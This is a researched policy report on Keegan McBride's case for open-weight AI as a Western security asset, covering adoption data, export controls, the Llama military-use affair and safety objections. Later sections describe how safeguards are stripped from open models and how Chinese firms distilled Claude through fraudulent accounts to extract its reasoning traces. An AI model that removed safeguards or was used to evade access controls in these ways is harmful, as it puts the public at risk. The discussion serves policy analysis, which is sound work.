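# Keegan McBride's case for open-source AI as a democratic national-security asset

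## Who Keegan McBride is and what the dispute over open models is about

Keegan McBride is a scholar of digital government and a policy adviser who argues that the United States and its allies should develop, fund and export open AI models, which anyone can download and run. If they don't, he expects Chinese firms to supply the models used in much of the world's critical infrastructure. He expects those models to bring with them what he calls techno-authoritarian norms, meaning the use of digital technology for censorship and state control. He first set out the full claim in June 2024 in *Open Source AI*, an essay for Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy at New York University.

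The essay took a side in a debate then under way in Washington over whether AI companies should be free to publish their most capable models. Some researchers and officials feared that publishing a model would give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them, including China's army. McBride thought it was more dangerous to leave open models to China.

### Career

McBride comes from Washington State and earned his master's degree and doctorate at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, a country whose digital public services he has studied. He then did postdoctoral research at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin before becoming a lecturer in AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to CNAS's *Dr. Keegan McBride*. At Oxford he also directed a master's course and led the institute's *Bureaucracy and Artificial Intelligence*, a research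 project on how public administrations fit AI systems into their existing habits and values. The plan was to compare four AI projects, in Denmark, Estonia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

McBride's field is the state and the technology it runs on, rather than machine learning or military strategy, and this seems to shape what he worries about. When asked on a Just Security podcast in early 2025 why leadership in AI matters, he compared AI to the internet. He said the countries that built the internet's infrastructure early have had huge advantages since, and guessed that AI has the same potential. Most of his argument about open models treats AI as infrastructure that other countries will build on and then find hard to replace.

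McBride's security career began in March 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, appointed him an adjunct fellow in its technology programme (CNAS, 2024). He has since become an adjunct senior fellow there and a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy.

In 2025 he left Oxford for the Tony Blair Institute, which the former British prime minister founded and which advises governments. Some online biographies are out of date. The page for a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025), *The Open Questions Surrounding Open Source AI*, lists him first as a senior policy adviser at the institute and further down as an Oxford lecturer. Lawfare's author page, *Keegan McBride*, and his CNAS biography also still list the Oxford post. The most recent dated notice is the Oxford Internet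 Institute's *Tech Geopolitics* (2026), for a talk he gave in Oxford on 1 June 2026. It lists him as the Tony Blair Institute's Director for Science and Technology Policy and as a former Oxford lecturer. The directorship is his main job in late 2026, and he also holds the two American fellowships and one at the Hertie School's digital governance centre.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Who has the file matters in practice because anyone with it and enough computing power can run the model.

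Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is a closed model because its weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. Users send questions to those servers and receive answers. Meta put the weights of its Llama model online for people to download, which makes Llama an open-weight model. To be open source in the strict sense, a model's developer must also publish the code and enough about the training data that an outsider could study how the model was made and, with enough money, build something like it. Most of the famous "open" models don't meet this standard. One that does is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle.

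McBride rarely uses "open source" in the strict sense. In *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* for Just Security, he and Dean W. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, define Llama as open-weight and in the next sentence count it among "open source AI providers", beside the French company Mistral and the Emirati model Falcon. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) explicitly equates open-source AI with open-weight models. Many people in the field use the term this way.

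The June 2024 essay opens with Linux and Python, free software that much of the digital world relies on, but open-weight models are only partly comparable. A programmer can read Linux line by line to find and fix a fault, but can't read a model's weights that way. Users can test a downloaded model, alter it and examine its internals, but they usually won't learn what data it was trained on. Open-weight models therefore have some of the advantages of open-source software (low cost, free reuse, no single seller), but only part of the security that comes from many people reading the code.

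A user who holds the file mainly gains independence from the developer. A hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines, so confidential records never leave the building. It can also train the model further on its own data, which practitioners call fine-tuning, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper that his country is fine-tuning a national language model and chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as its base. For him, sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box."

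Closed services often allow some customisation too, but on the seller's terms and only while the seller permits it. McBride and Ball mention that OpenAI has blocked access to its models from China. DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025, offered the model both through its own service and as a download. Shortly after the release, the service stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, attributed this to a shortage of computing power when he appeared on the podcast with McBride. Anyone abroad with suitable hardware could still download R1 and run it.

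Running an open model requires suitable hardware and people who know how to use it. The Tony Blair Institute warns governments that an open model costs nothing to obtain but a lot to adapt and operate, and that an off-the-shelf service will be cheaper for some general purposes.

An open model gives users independence by reducing the developer's control. A company that serves a closed model can watch for dangerous use, cut off an abuser and correct a fault for everyone at once. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this with copies that other people hold. McBride and Ball acknowledge in Just Security that hostile users can strip out a model's safety features and that the original developer cannot see what they then do with it. The developer also gives up some business, since another firm can run the same model and sell access to it.

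They add that closed models leak as well. In a technique called distillation, a rival can question a closed model many thousands of times and train its own model on the answers. Their evidence is that Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes told users it was Claude. This is suggestive at best, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts and a model could pick up the name from those. They are still right that keeping a model's weights private prevents rivals from simply copying the file but only partly protects the model's capabilities.

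### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The case for restriction started from concerns about models that did not yet exist. Advocates of regulation writing in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, conceded that nobody could be sure what the next generation of models would be able to do. They argued that intervention would be justified if models could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, attack safety-critical software, produce persuasive disinformation at scale, or evade human control. They thought this likely enough to warrant regulating the most advanced models, those trained with far more computing power than any before.

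Several early proposals sought to control AI at the earliest possible stage. McBride and Matthew Mittelsteadt, another technology-policy researcher, describe the reasoning in *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* for Just Security. Software is easy to hide and crosses borders undetected, so a government that wants to contain it should act before it exists, by licensing AI development or regulating the computing power that development needs. Such rules are hard to reconcile with open release. A licence can require a company to monitor its customers or withdraw a faulty product, and a company that has given away the weights can't comply. A debate about safety conditions therefore easily became a debate about whether open developers could publish.

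McBride had not always supported open models, at least not publicly. In June 2023, in *Regulation is Not Enough*, for Just Security, he wrote that rising digital authoritarianism called for action "to limit and control access to the world's most advanced AI technologies." Like his later essays, it discusses China as a rival and the importance of cables, chips and data centres, but it does not mention open models. A year later he was warning that limits on open development would help China. None of his three 2024 essays on openness and competition explains the shift, though the September one suggests a likely reason, since it discusses at length how smuggling and redesigned chips had weakened the American export controls of October 2022. The two positions may also be compatible if the access he wanted to limit in 2023 was mainly access to hardware, but his emphasis still changed a great deal.

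The US government's answer came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the work. It asked for public comment in February 2024 and received 332 replies, according to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. "Dual-use" here refers to general-purpose models that could also do serious harm.

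On 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but refrain from restricting open weights "for currently available systems." McBride and Ball fairly cite the report as support, since NTIA spoke of embracing openness in its announcement. But NTIA also wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence on open models, be ready to act on it, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights in the future. The advice was about the models of mid-2024, so it supports McBride's position at that time but doesn't show what NTIA would have said about a model released two years later.

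By then, others were discussing open models in military terms. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a preliminary assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, appeared that August. On 1 November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pressed for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing weights. Within the week, McBride and Ball replied that the Llama model dated from early 2023 and that China already had models of its own that matched or beat what American firms were releasing.

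The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 then moved toward their position, treating open models as an asset for spreading American technology. The Tony Blair Institute's paper contrasts this change with the Biden years. The dispute continued, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a coalition of technology companies that opposes a ban on open weights, arguing that closed models can also be breached and misused. Chinese competition has also become more concrete since 2024. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a Brookings podcast prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3, Chan says China's mostly open models have about 90% of the capabilities of American ones, at lower prices.

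### The main texts

McBride has made the case in short essays and in conversation, often with co-authors, and never in a book-length treatment. The texts that matter most are these:

- 29 June 2023: *Regulation is Not Enough*, by McBride alone, from before the turn to open models.
- 4 January 2024: *It's Not Just Technology*, with Kayla Blomquist, on what it means to lead in AI. Like the next three it appeared in Just Security.
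- 6 June 2024: *Open Source AI: The Overlooked National Security Imperative*, the first full statement of the claim.
- 17 September 2024: *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, with Mittelsteadt, against export controls on AI software.
- 7 November 2024: *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, with Ball, the reply to the Llama affair.
- 4 February 2025: the Just Security podcast on DeepSeek, with Heim and the researcher and investor Lauren Wagner. McBride predicts here that properly enforced export controls would leave Chinese firms struggling to spread their models abroad, a more hopeful view of controls than his essays take.
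- 19 April 2025: *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, a co-written essay that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, carries on its website with McBride credited as co-author. It first ran in RealClearDefense and adds the complaint that American trade and chip policy was driving allies away.
- 25 April 2025: *Shaping the World's AI Future*, in Just Security, on whether the United States should put the most capable technology ahead of the widest adoption.
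- 21 August 2025: the Lawfare podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, in which McBride discusses open models with Nathan Lambert, who works on model training at the Allen Institute for AI.
- 9 February 2026: *Open Source: How Middle Powers Can Build Influence in the Age of AI*, from the Tony Blair Institute. This is an institutional paper written for countries that cannot compete in building the most advanced models, and its positions belong to the institute rather than to McBride personally.

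## The argument that open models serve democratic security

McBride has never set his case out as a list of premises, but his two 2024 essays on open models for Just Security and the co-written essay of April 2025 rest on the same four claims:

1. AI will run on open components, as the internet runs on Linux.
2. Whoever builds those components gains influence over the people who depend on them, and models carry their makers' values.
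3. Most countries can't afford to train advanced models, so they will adopt good ones that are free to download.
4. China will supply such models whatever the West does.

If all four are true, open models would remain plentiful under Western restrictions, but more of them would be Chinese. McBride concludes that democracies should compete to supply them. In Just Security in June 2024, he asked governments to revise procurement rules so that agencies use more open AI, fund its development, agree with other countries to develop it jointly, and support its export. He gave no budgets or draft rules. In the 2025 essay, on the R Street Institute's website, he and his co-writer are a little more specific about export. They suggest promoting American open models as part of digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as those for identity and payments) in markets that China is courting.

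McBride's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that Western open models would win users who would otherwise pick Chinese ones.

### How far the Linux comparison goes

The comparison works best for the software around the models. The Tony Blair Institute reports more than 3.8 billion downloads of scikit-learn, an open machine-learning library that began in French public research. It also reports that 89% of firms using AI rely on some open components.

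A company can write its software in Python, run it on Linux and still send every question to a closed model. The institute illustrates how much the surrounding tools matter with Claude Code, a coding assistant that Anthropic built around a closed model. The institute also reports that 63% of companies already use an open model, but that figure would include companies that tried one once as well as companies that depend on one. AI will certainly use a great deal of open software, but it is much less certain that its most important models will be open, and McBride's claims about influence are mostly about models.

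### Who supplies the free models

McBride wrote in June 2024 that Chinese startups had already begun to win the open-source race. He was early, judging by the download counts in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. American models still led in March 2025, with 177 million total downloads to 97 million for Chinese models. Chinese models took the lead that summer, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to 723 million for American models.

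Nathan Lambert, who discussed open models with McBride on the Lawfare podcast, campaigns for more American investment in them, so an alarming number helps his case. But other counts also show China with a large share. Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41% of its downloads over a year, and The Decoder reports a 2025 count with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. The Tony Blair Institute estimated in February 2026 that China had 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption and the United States 25 to 30%. The institute takes its download charts from Lambert's project, so its estimate may not be independent of his.

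The latest figures suggest a wider gap. Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 through mid-August, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Fortune (2026), citing the same Hugging Face report, gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. In November, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), in the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, put total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. That number comes from China's industry ministry, and the newspaper does not explain the method.

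Download counts are a limited measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A ministry that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million citizens also counts as one download. Models with under a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, while models above 100 billion account for 1%, according to Tencent Tech's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises a Hugging Face report from summer 2026.

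Paid use is a better test, and by that measure China's rise is steeper. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many different models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare models, and they may not resemble government users such as a health ministry.

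The only evidence of what governments choose comes from individual cases, which mostly support McBride's claim that countries will build on free models. India, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden have all adapted existing open models to their own languages, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Singapore's national AI programme built one version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Qwen and another on Google's Gemma. Ukraine also chose Gemma, so some governments are evidently still willing to build on American models.

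### Whether the free models are good enough

Free models also have to be good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. It found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months. A model four months behind the frontier is good enough to summarise case files or answer questions about taxes.

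The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of 4 to 7 months in August.

DeepSeek's R1 brought all this to politicians' attention. In the April 2025 essay, McBride and his co-writer repeated descriptions of it as a "wake-up call" and a "Sputnik moment", and wrote that many countries were turning from the United States towards Beijing as China released its models. They named no such country, and American models were still ahead in total downloads. Their more careful point was that Chinese models appeal even to governments that accept there are risks, because the models are cheap and available, "especially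 without American alternatives". That point has held up well, though Qwen, which attracted far less attention in Washington than DeepSeek, accounts for about four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's count.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July 2026, is at the other end of the size range. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). In British and American government tests of its ability to attack computer systems, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, which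 included turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. A model that is weak at such tasks can still be very attractive to a foreign ministry or a bank. In November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro.

### Will China keep supplying them?

McBride wrote with Ball in Just Security that China meant to compete in open-source AI regardless of Western policy, and so far it has. But each release is a company's decision, and the companies' reasons could change. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread K3 well beyond Moonshot's own hardware. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, it would have less reason to give its best work away. Alibaba already holds back some of its models. Epoch AI's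 table lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service.

The American side of the comparison is more worrying for McBride. Meta, whose Llama was his and Ball's main American example, released Muse Spark as a closed service in April 2026. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. According to Tencent Tech, most of the very large open models that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, with exceptions from Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

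When American firms release good open models, people use them. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with the norm for its size and age. Gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the normal number, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below it. This is the best evidence for the unstated step in McBride's argument, because it suggests that the American problem is a shortage of models rather than a settled preference among users for Chinese ones.

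### Do models carry their makers' values?

McBride's most striking claim, and his least supported, is that a Chinese-built AI future would be "embedded with" techno-authoritarian values. His evidence in June 2024 was China's record of censorship at home and its export of "smart city" systems. But a downloaded model doesn't come with the cameras, servers and continuing supplier involvement that a smart-city contract usually includes.

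Researchers have since shown that models differ politically. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked more than a dozen models to describe roughly 4,000 political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Western and non-Western models rated figures from geopolitical conflicts differently. The same model's ratings also varied by language, with critics of Beijing faring worse in Chinese than in English. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. The centre works for the American side of this rivalry, but its finding is unsurprising because Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the party's line.

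American models have political leanings too. David Rozado gave 11 political-orientation tests to 24 chat models for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most scored left of centre. He found that a modest amount of further training could move a model to a chosen point on the political spectrum.

That last finding is important for open models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025. It identified about 300 topics that China censors, trained the model further on some 40,000 prompts about them, and tested the result on more than 1,000 examples. Perplexity reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as before. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller Perplexity model of the same kind was free of censorship at full precision,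 but that some of the party-line refusals came back when the researchers compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. They also tested a DeepSeek model built on Llama, an American model into which DeepSeek had trained Chinese censorship.

So the values in a model come largely from whoever trained it last. This makes McBride's claim weaker for governments with capable engineers and a reason to look for bias. The claim remains fairly strong for people who use a model without retraining it, who are probably most users. Even then, a chatbot that avoids the subject of Taiwan falls far short of a state controlling its citizens. The government running the model decides whether to use it for that kind of control, and it could use an American model.

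### Do downloads give the maker lasting power?

Popular open models have not stayed popular for long. European models, mostly from Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta had 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later it no longer appeared in the figures. Meta's decline suggests that wide use does not give a maker a firm hold on its users.

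Some evidence supports the other side. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new adaptations after a year with few releases, so some developers do stay with models they know. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback effect in which wide use of Chinese models speeds their improvement, which then widens their use further. That would give China an advantage in developing the next model but would not guarantee its success.

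Other companies can also profit from a popular model. Nvidia and AMD, the American chipmakers, published more new model repositories in 2026 than anyone else, many of them tuned to run well on their own chips. Some of this work uses Chinese models to help sell American hardware. Model suppliers have so far kept their influence for closer to a year or two, and only while they keep releasing good models, rather than for the decades that McBride's comparison with the early internet suggests.

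### Is there a race to win?

Critics of American AI policy have challenged the idea of an AI race. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl rejects the notion of one finish line and one victor, and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. Arbel and Tokson (2026) develop the objection in detail in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

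Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no achievement that would settle it, as the Moon landing settled the space race. A country that gets ahead would have to cripple its rival to stay ahead for good. Knowledge also leaks, so one country's progress can speed up its rival's. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Its success showed other developers that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has described Chinese firms using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In the commercial market, Arbel and Tokson see little that ties customers to the leader, since users often switch models for price or convenience. They allow that AI able to improve itself might give a more durable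 lead, but doubt that the gains would compound for long.

McBride can accept most of this. His titles often refer to races, but his argument is about whose models people use, which doesn't require a race with an end. In the 2025 essay, he and his co-writer treat being first to build artificial general intelligence as a short-term goal, and say it would work as a strategy only if the rest of the world also came to depend on American AI. The leaks even support his case, because if a rival can catch up in four months without the weights, keeping them private delays rivals less than defenders of secrecy hope.

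The point about switching is a stronger objection. If customers can leave easily, supplying them this year gives the supplier little power over them next year, and there is less reason to treat China's current lead as an emergency. McBride's best answer would be that governments change systems far more slowly than developers on OpenRouter do. That is plausible, but his essays offer no evidence for it. He also says little about Arbel and Tokson's greatest worry, that governments and companies in a race will cut corners on safety.

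### The turn in US policy

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought American policy much closer to McBride's position. It said open models had "geostrategic value" and called for leading American ones "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and told officials to widen researchers' access to computing power and to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

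In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. The federal government's purchasing agency cleared Llama for official use that September, but it had also just arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar. An executive order promotes the export of American chips, models and applications as packages, but it doesn't require the models to be open. McBride's proposal for international agreements on developing open AI has made the least progress.

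Dean Ball, who co-wrote an essay with McBride in November 2024, joined the White House in 2025 and helped draft the plan. That isn't evidence that the essays changed anyone's mind. DeepSeek had alarmed Washington by then, and in his April essay McBride quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, already promising to make American technology easier to export.

Ball has since warned, in a post that Krywko quotes, that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism." By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

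## The case against export controls and licensing, and the safety objections

McBride supports open models and opposes the main alternative, keeping the best American AI from China by law. He and Mittelsteadt set out their objections in Just Security in September 2024, when the Biden administration was reportedly considering export restrictions on closed models. Washington was already struggling to control chips, which customs officers can at least find and count. McBride and Mittelsteadt expected software to be harder to control, partly because an inspector who can't see the source code may be unable to tell a restricted AI system from any other program.

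McBride and Mittelsteadt thought early proposals to license developers or regulate computing power made more sense when a handful of firms built all the good models. By 2024, they wrote, many open models performed nearly as well as closed ones. A foreign buyer who couldn't get an American model could find a similar one elsewhere, so controls would drive customers away from American firms and do little for security.

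The doubtful step in this argument is the number of developers, since many organisations adapt models but few train large ones from scratch. A licensing authority would still have a fairly short list of firms to watch. Its bigger problem is that several of them are in China, where an American licence has no force.

Closed models are also easier to control than the essay suggests, because customers reach them through the developer's servers. In June 2026 an export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the shutdown lasted 18 days and helped Chinese developers. McBride and Mittelsteadt had predicted this effect on buyers.

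### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It had three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the United States' closest partners, which could buy chips almost freely. The National (2025) lists 18, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan.
- **Tier 2:** every country outside the other two tiers. Each had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which it could double by giving Washington certain assurances, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.
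- **Tier 3:** Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, which the rule aimed to keep from getting the chips at all.

The quotas were a response to smuggling. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that officials couldn't track every shipment, so they tried to reduce the number of spare chips abroad that might end up in China.

In their April 2025 essay for the R Street Institute, McBride and his co-writer complained that Washington was in effect deciding who should be able to develop cutting-edge AI, and that its export-control rule put many allies in the second tier. The first tier left out Estonia and Poland, both NATO members. McBride and his co-writer blame poorly communicated export controls for a wider effort abroad to replace American suppliers. But they name no country that dropped an American supplier because of the rule, and they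 add that trade disputes were worsening the same tensions.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the AI diffusion rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover weights that anyone could download. The rule did not restrict open models, so McBride's complaint is that it alienated buyers.

Washington never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not, and on 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department rescinded most of it, including the control on closed weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's new rule also tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount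 equals about 760 high-end chips, by the conversion Perkins Coie used for the old quotas. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too.

The government has dropped its control on model weights and extended its controls on hardware. It is hard to say whether McBride would approve of the extended hardware controls. In February 2025 he predicted that well-enforced chip controls would hold Chinese firms back abroad. Two months later, he and his co-writer stressed that smuggling and weak enforcement still left China with the computing power it needed. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the problem is enforcement.

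### Did American controls push China towards open models?

McBride and Ball wrote in Just Security that China was responding to growing American restrictions by investing heavily in open source for everything from chips to AI models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such a response in programmers' behaviour.

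They took four dates on which American policy changed, from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to a revision of the export rules in December 2024. Around each date they counted how often users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, copied language-model projects. Copying rose by an average of 0.143 copies per project per week in the group they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group. After the chip controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards techniques that let models run with less computing power.

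This evidence is weaker than it looks because Jin and colleagues sorted users by the time of day, counting activity before about six in the evening as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub normally records times in Universal Time. If these records do too, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released its V3 model within five weeks of the December 2024 date, which could have caused a burst of copying by itself.

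The timing of Chinese policy is also a problem for the claim. The study traces official support for open and collaborative development to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and China's 2021 Five-Year Plan backed open-source communities. Both came before the October 2022 controls. American pressure may well have strengthened the policy but didn't start it, and Jin and colleagues report only an association.

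The study also concerns restrictions on chips, so it can't show how China would react if American firms stopped publishing weights. It did find that Chinese developers use American open models extensively. A ban would deprive them of future ones, though Qwen and DeepSeek are obvious substitutes.

### What the Llama case proves

Researchers linked to China's army used a Llama model for military purposes without needing Meta's permission. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it once the weights were public. McCaul said the ENFORCE Act was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands." The bill would have clarified and extended export law's reach over AI software and related support services. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

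McBride and Ball replied that Llama 1 was old and that China already had models as good. They noted that some Chinese models were in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. This is a good answer about Llama 1 in particular, because by the time of the report, keeping it from the Chinese army would have denied the army very little.

The reply works only when China already has something comparable. McBride wants American firms to publish models good enough to win users back from Chinese ones, and the better those models are, the less the reply applies to them. In government tests of cyberattack ability, for example, Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as leading American models. If an American company published the weights of a model as capable as those, the Chinese army would gain cyberattack abilities that K3 could not give it.

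### How much closed models leak

McBride and Ball's fallback argument is that Chinese firms could "easily" use distillation, which means training a rival model on a closed model's answers. Their evidence was weak in 2024 but is stronger now. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic reported further attempts on an industrial scale in October 2026, in addition to the fraudulent accounts it had already described. Some of these attempts targeted the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers, because a rival can learn more from those than from the answers alone.

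But copying a model through thousands of fake accounts isn't easy. Anthropic was also able to respond by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped copiers extract the model's reasoning. A company can't impose such a restriction on weights it has already published. The copier also still has to pay to train a new model, and gets much less than it would from a download, because the new model imitates only some of the original's answers.

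### The safety objection

Safety advocates worry about other possible users as well as China's army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, starts from the fact that a developer can't recall published weights, even if it turns out that the model can help someone make a pathogen.

The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it built in. The same three researchers write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for something harmless, and standard tests often miss the change. Methods for making safeguards harder to remove, or for erasing dangerous knowledge from a model,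 are at an early stage.

Open models also trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model, where the developer can monitor its use, may soon be available in a model that nobody monitors. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which drew on experts from 30 countries, described future models as likely to significantly help people with average expertise make a pathogen or automate a cyberattack. Özcan and colleagues concede that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has happened yet, but they argue that waiting for it to happen to find out whether the danger is real would risk serious harm.

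McBride and Ball conceded the points about safeguards and monitoring. McBride answers that Chinese firms will publish capable models anyway, so American restraint would affect who supplies the danger more than how much danger there is. The short lag supports his argument, but even a short delay helps defenders. If closed models can find serious software flaws six months before open ones can, defenders have six months to repair them.

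OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss shows a difficulty with judging the danger of each release against that of models already available. Before publishing the model, the company trained a version of it to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that, under this standard, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. McBride and Ball's reply about Llama has the same weakness.

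### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would let most models stay freely downloadable. They propose that developers test each advanced model against specific threats and open it only as far as the results justify. For a model above a danger threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others might experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous even for these restricted forms of access.

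This is a fair answer to McBride and Ball's warning that a policy built on fear of open models would end up blocking American AI from reaching "the world or, eventually, anyone at all," because it stops well short of that. But McBride has in mind users such as a hospital or ministry that wants to run a powerful model on its own machines, and a download reserved for researchers would not help them.

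A larger problem is that a developer can ignore the tiers. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but DeepSeek's updated R1, which they say beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was free to download. They hope that government testing institutes will agree on common standards. Until Chinese developers accept some version of those standards, McBride's point about who would fill the gap still applies.

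Critics of open release often agree with McBride about export controls. An essay in Just Security that favours judging open models one by one argues that controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse at home. It also warns that treating open-source AI as national power could encourage a reckless arms race.

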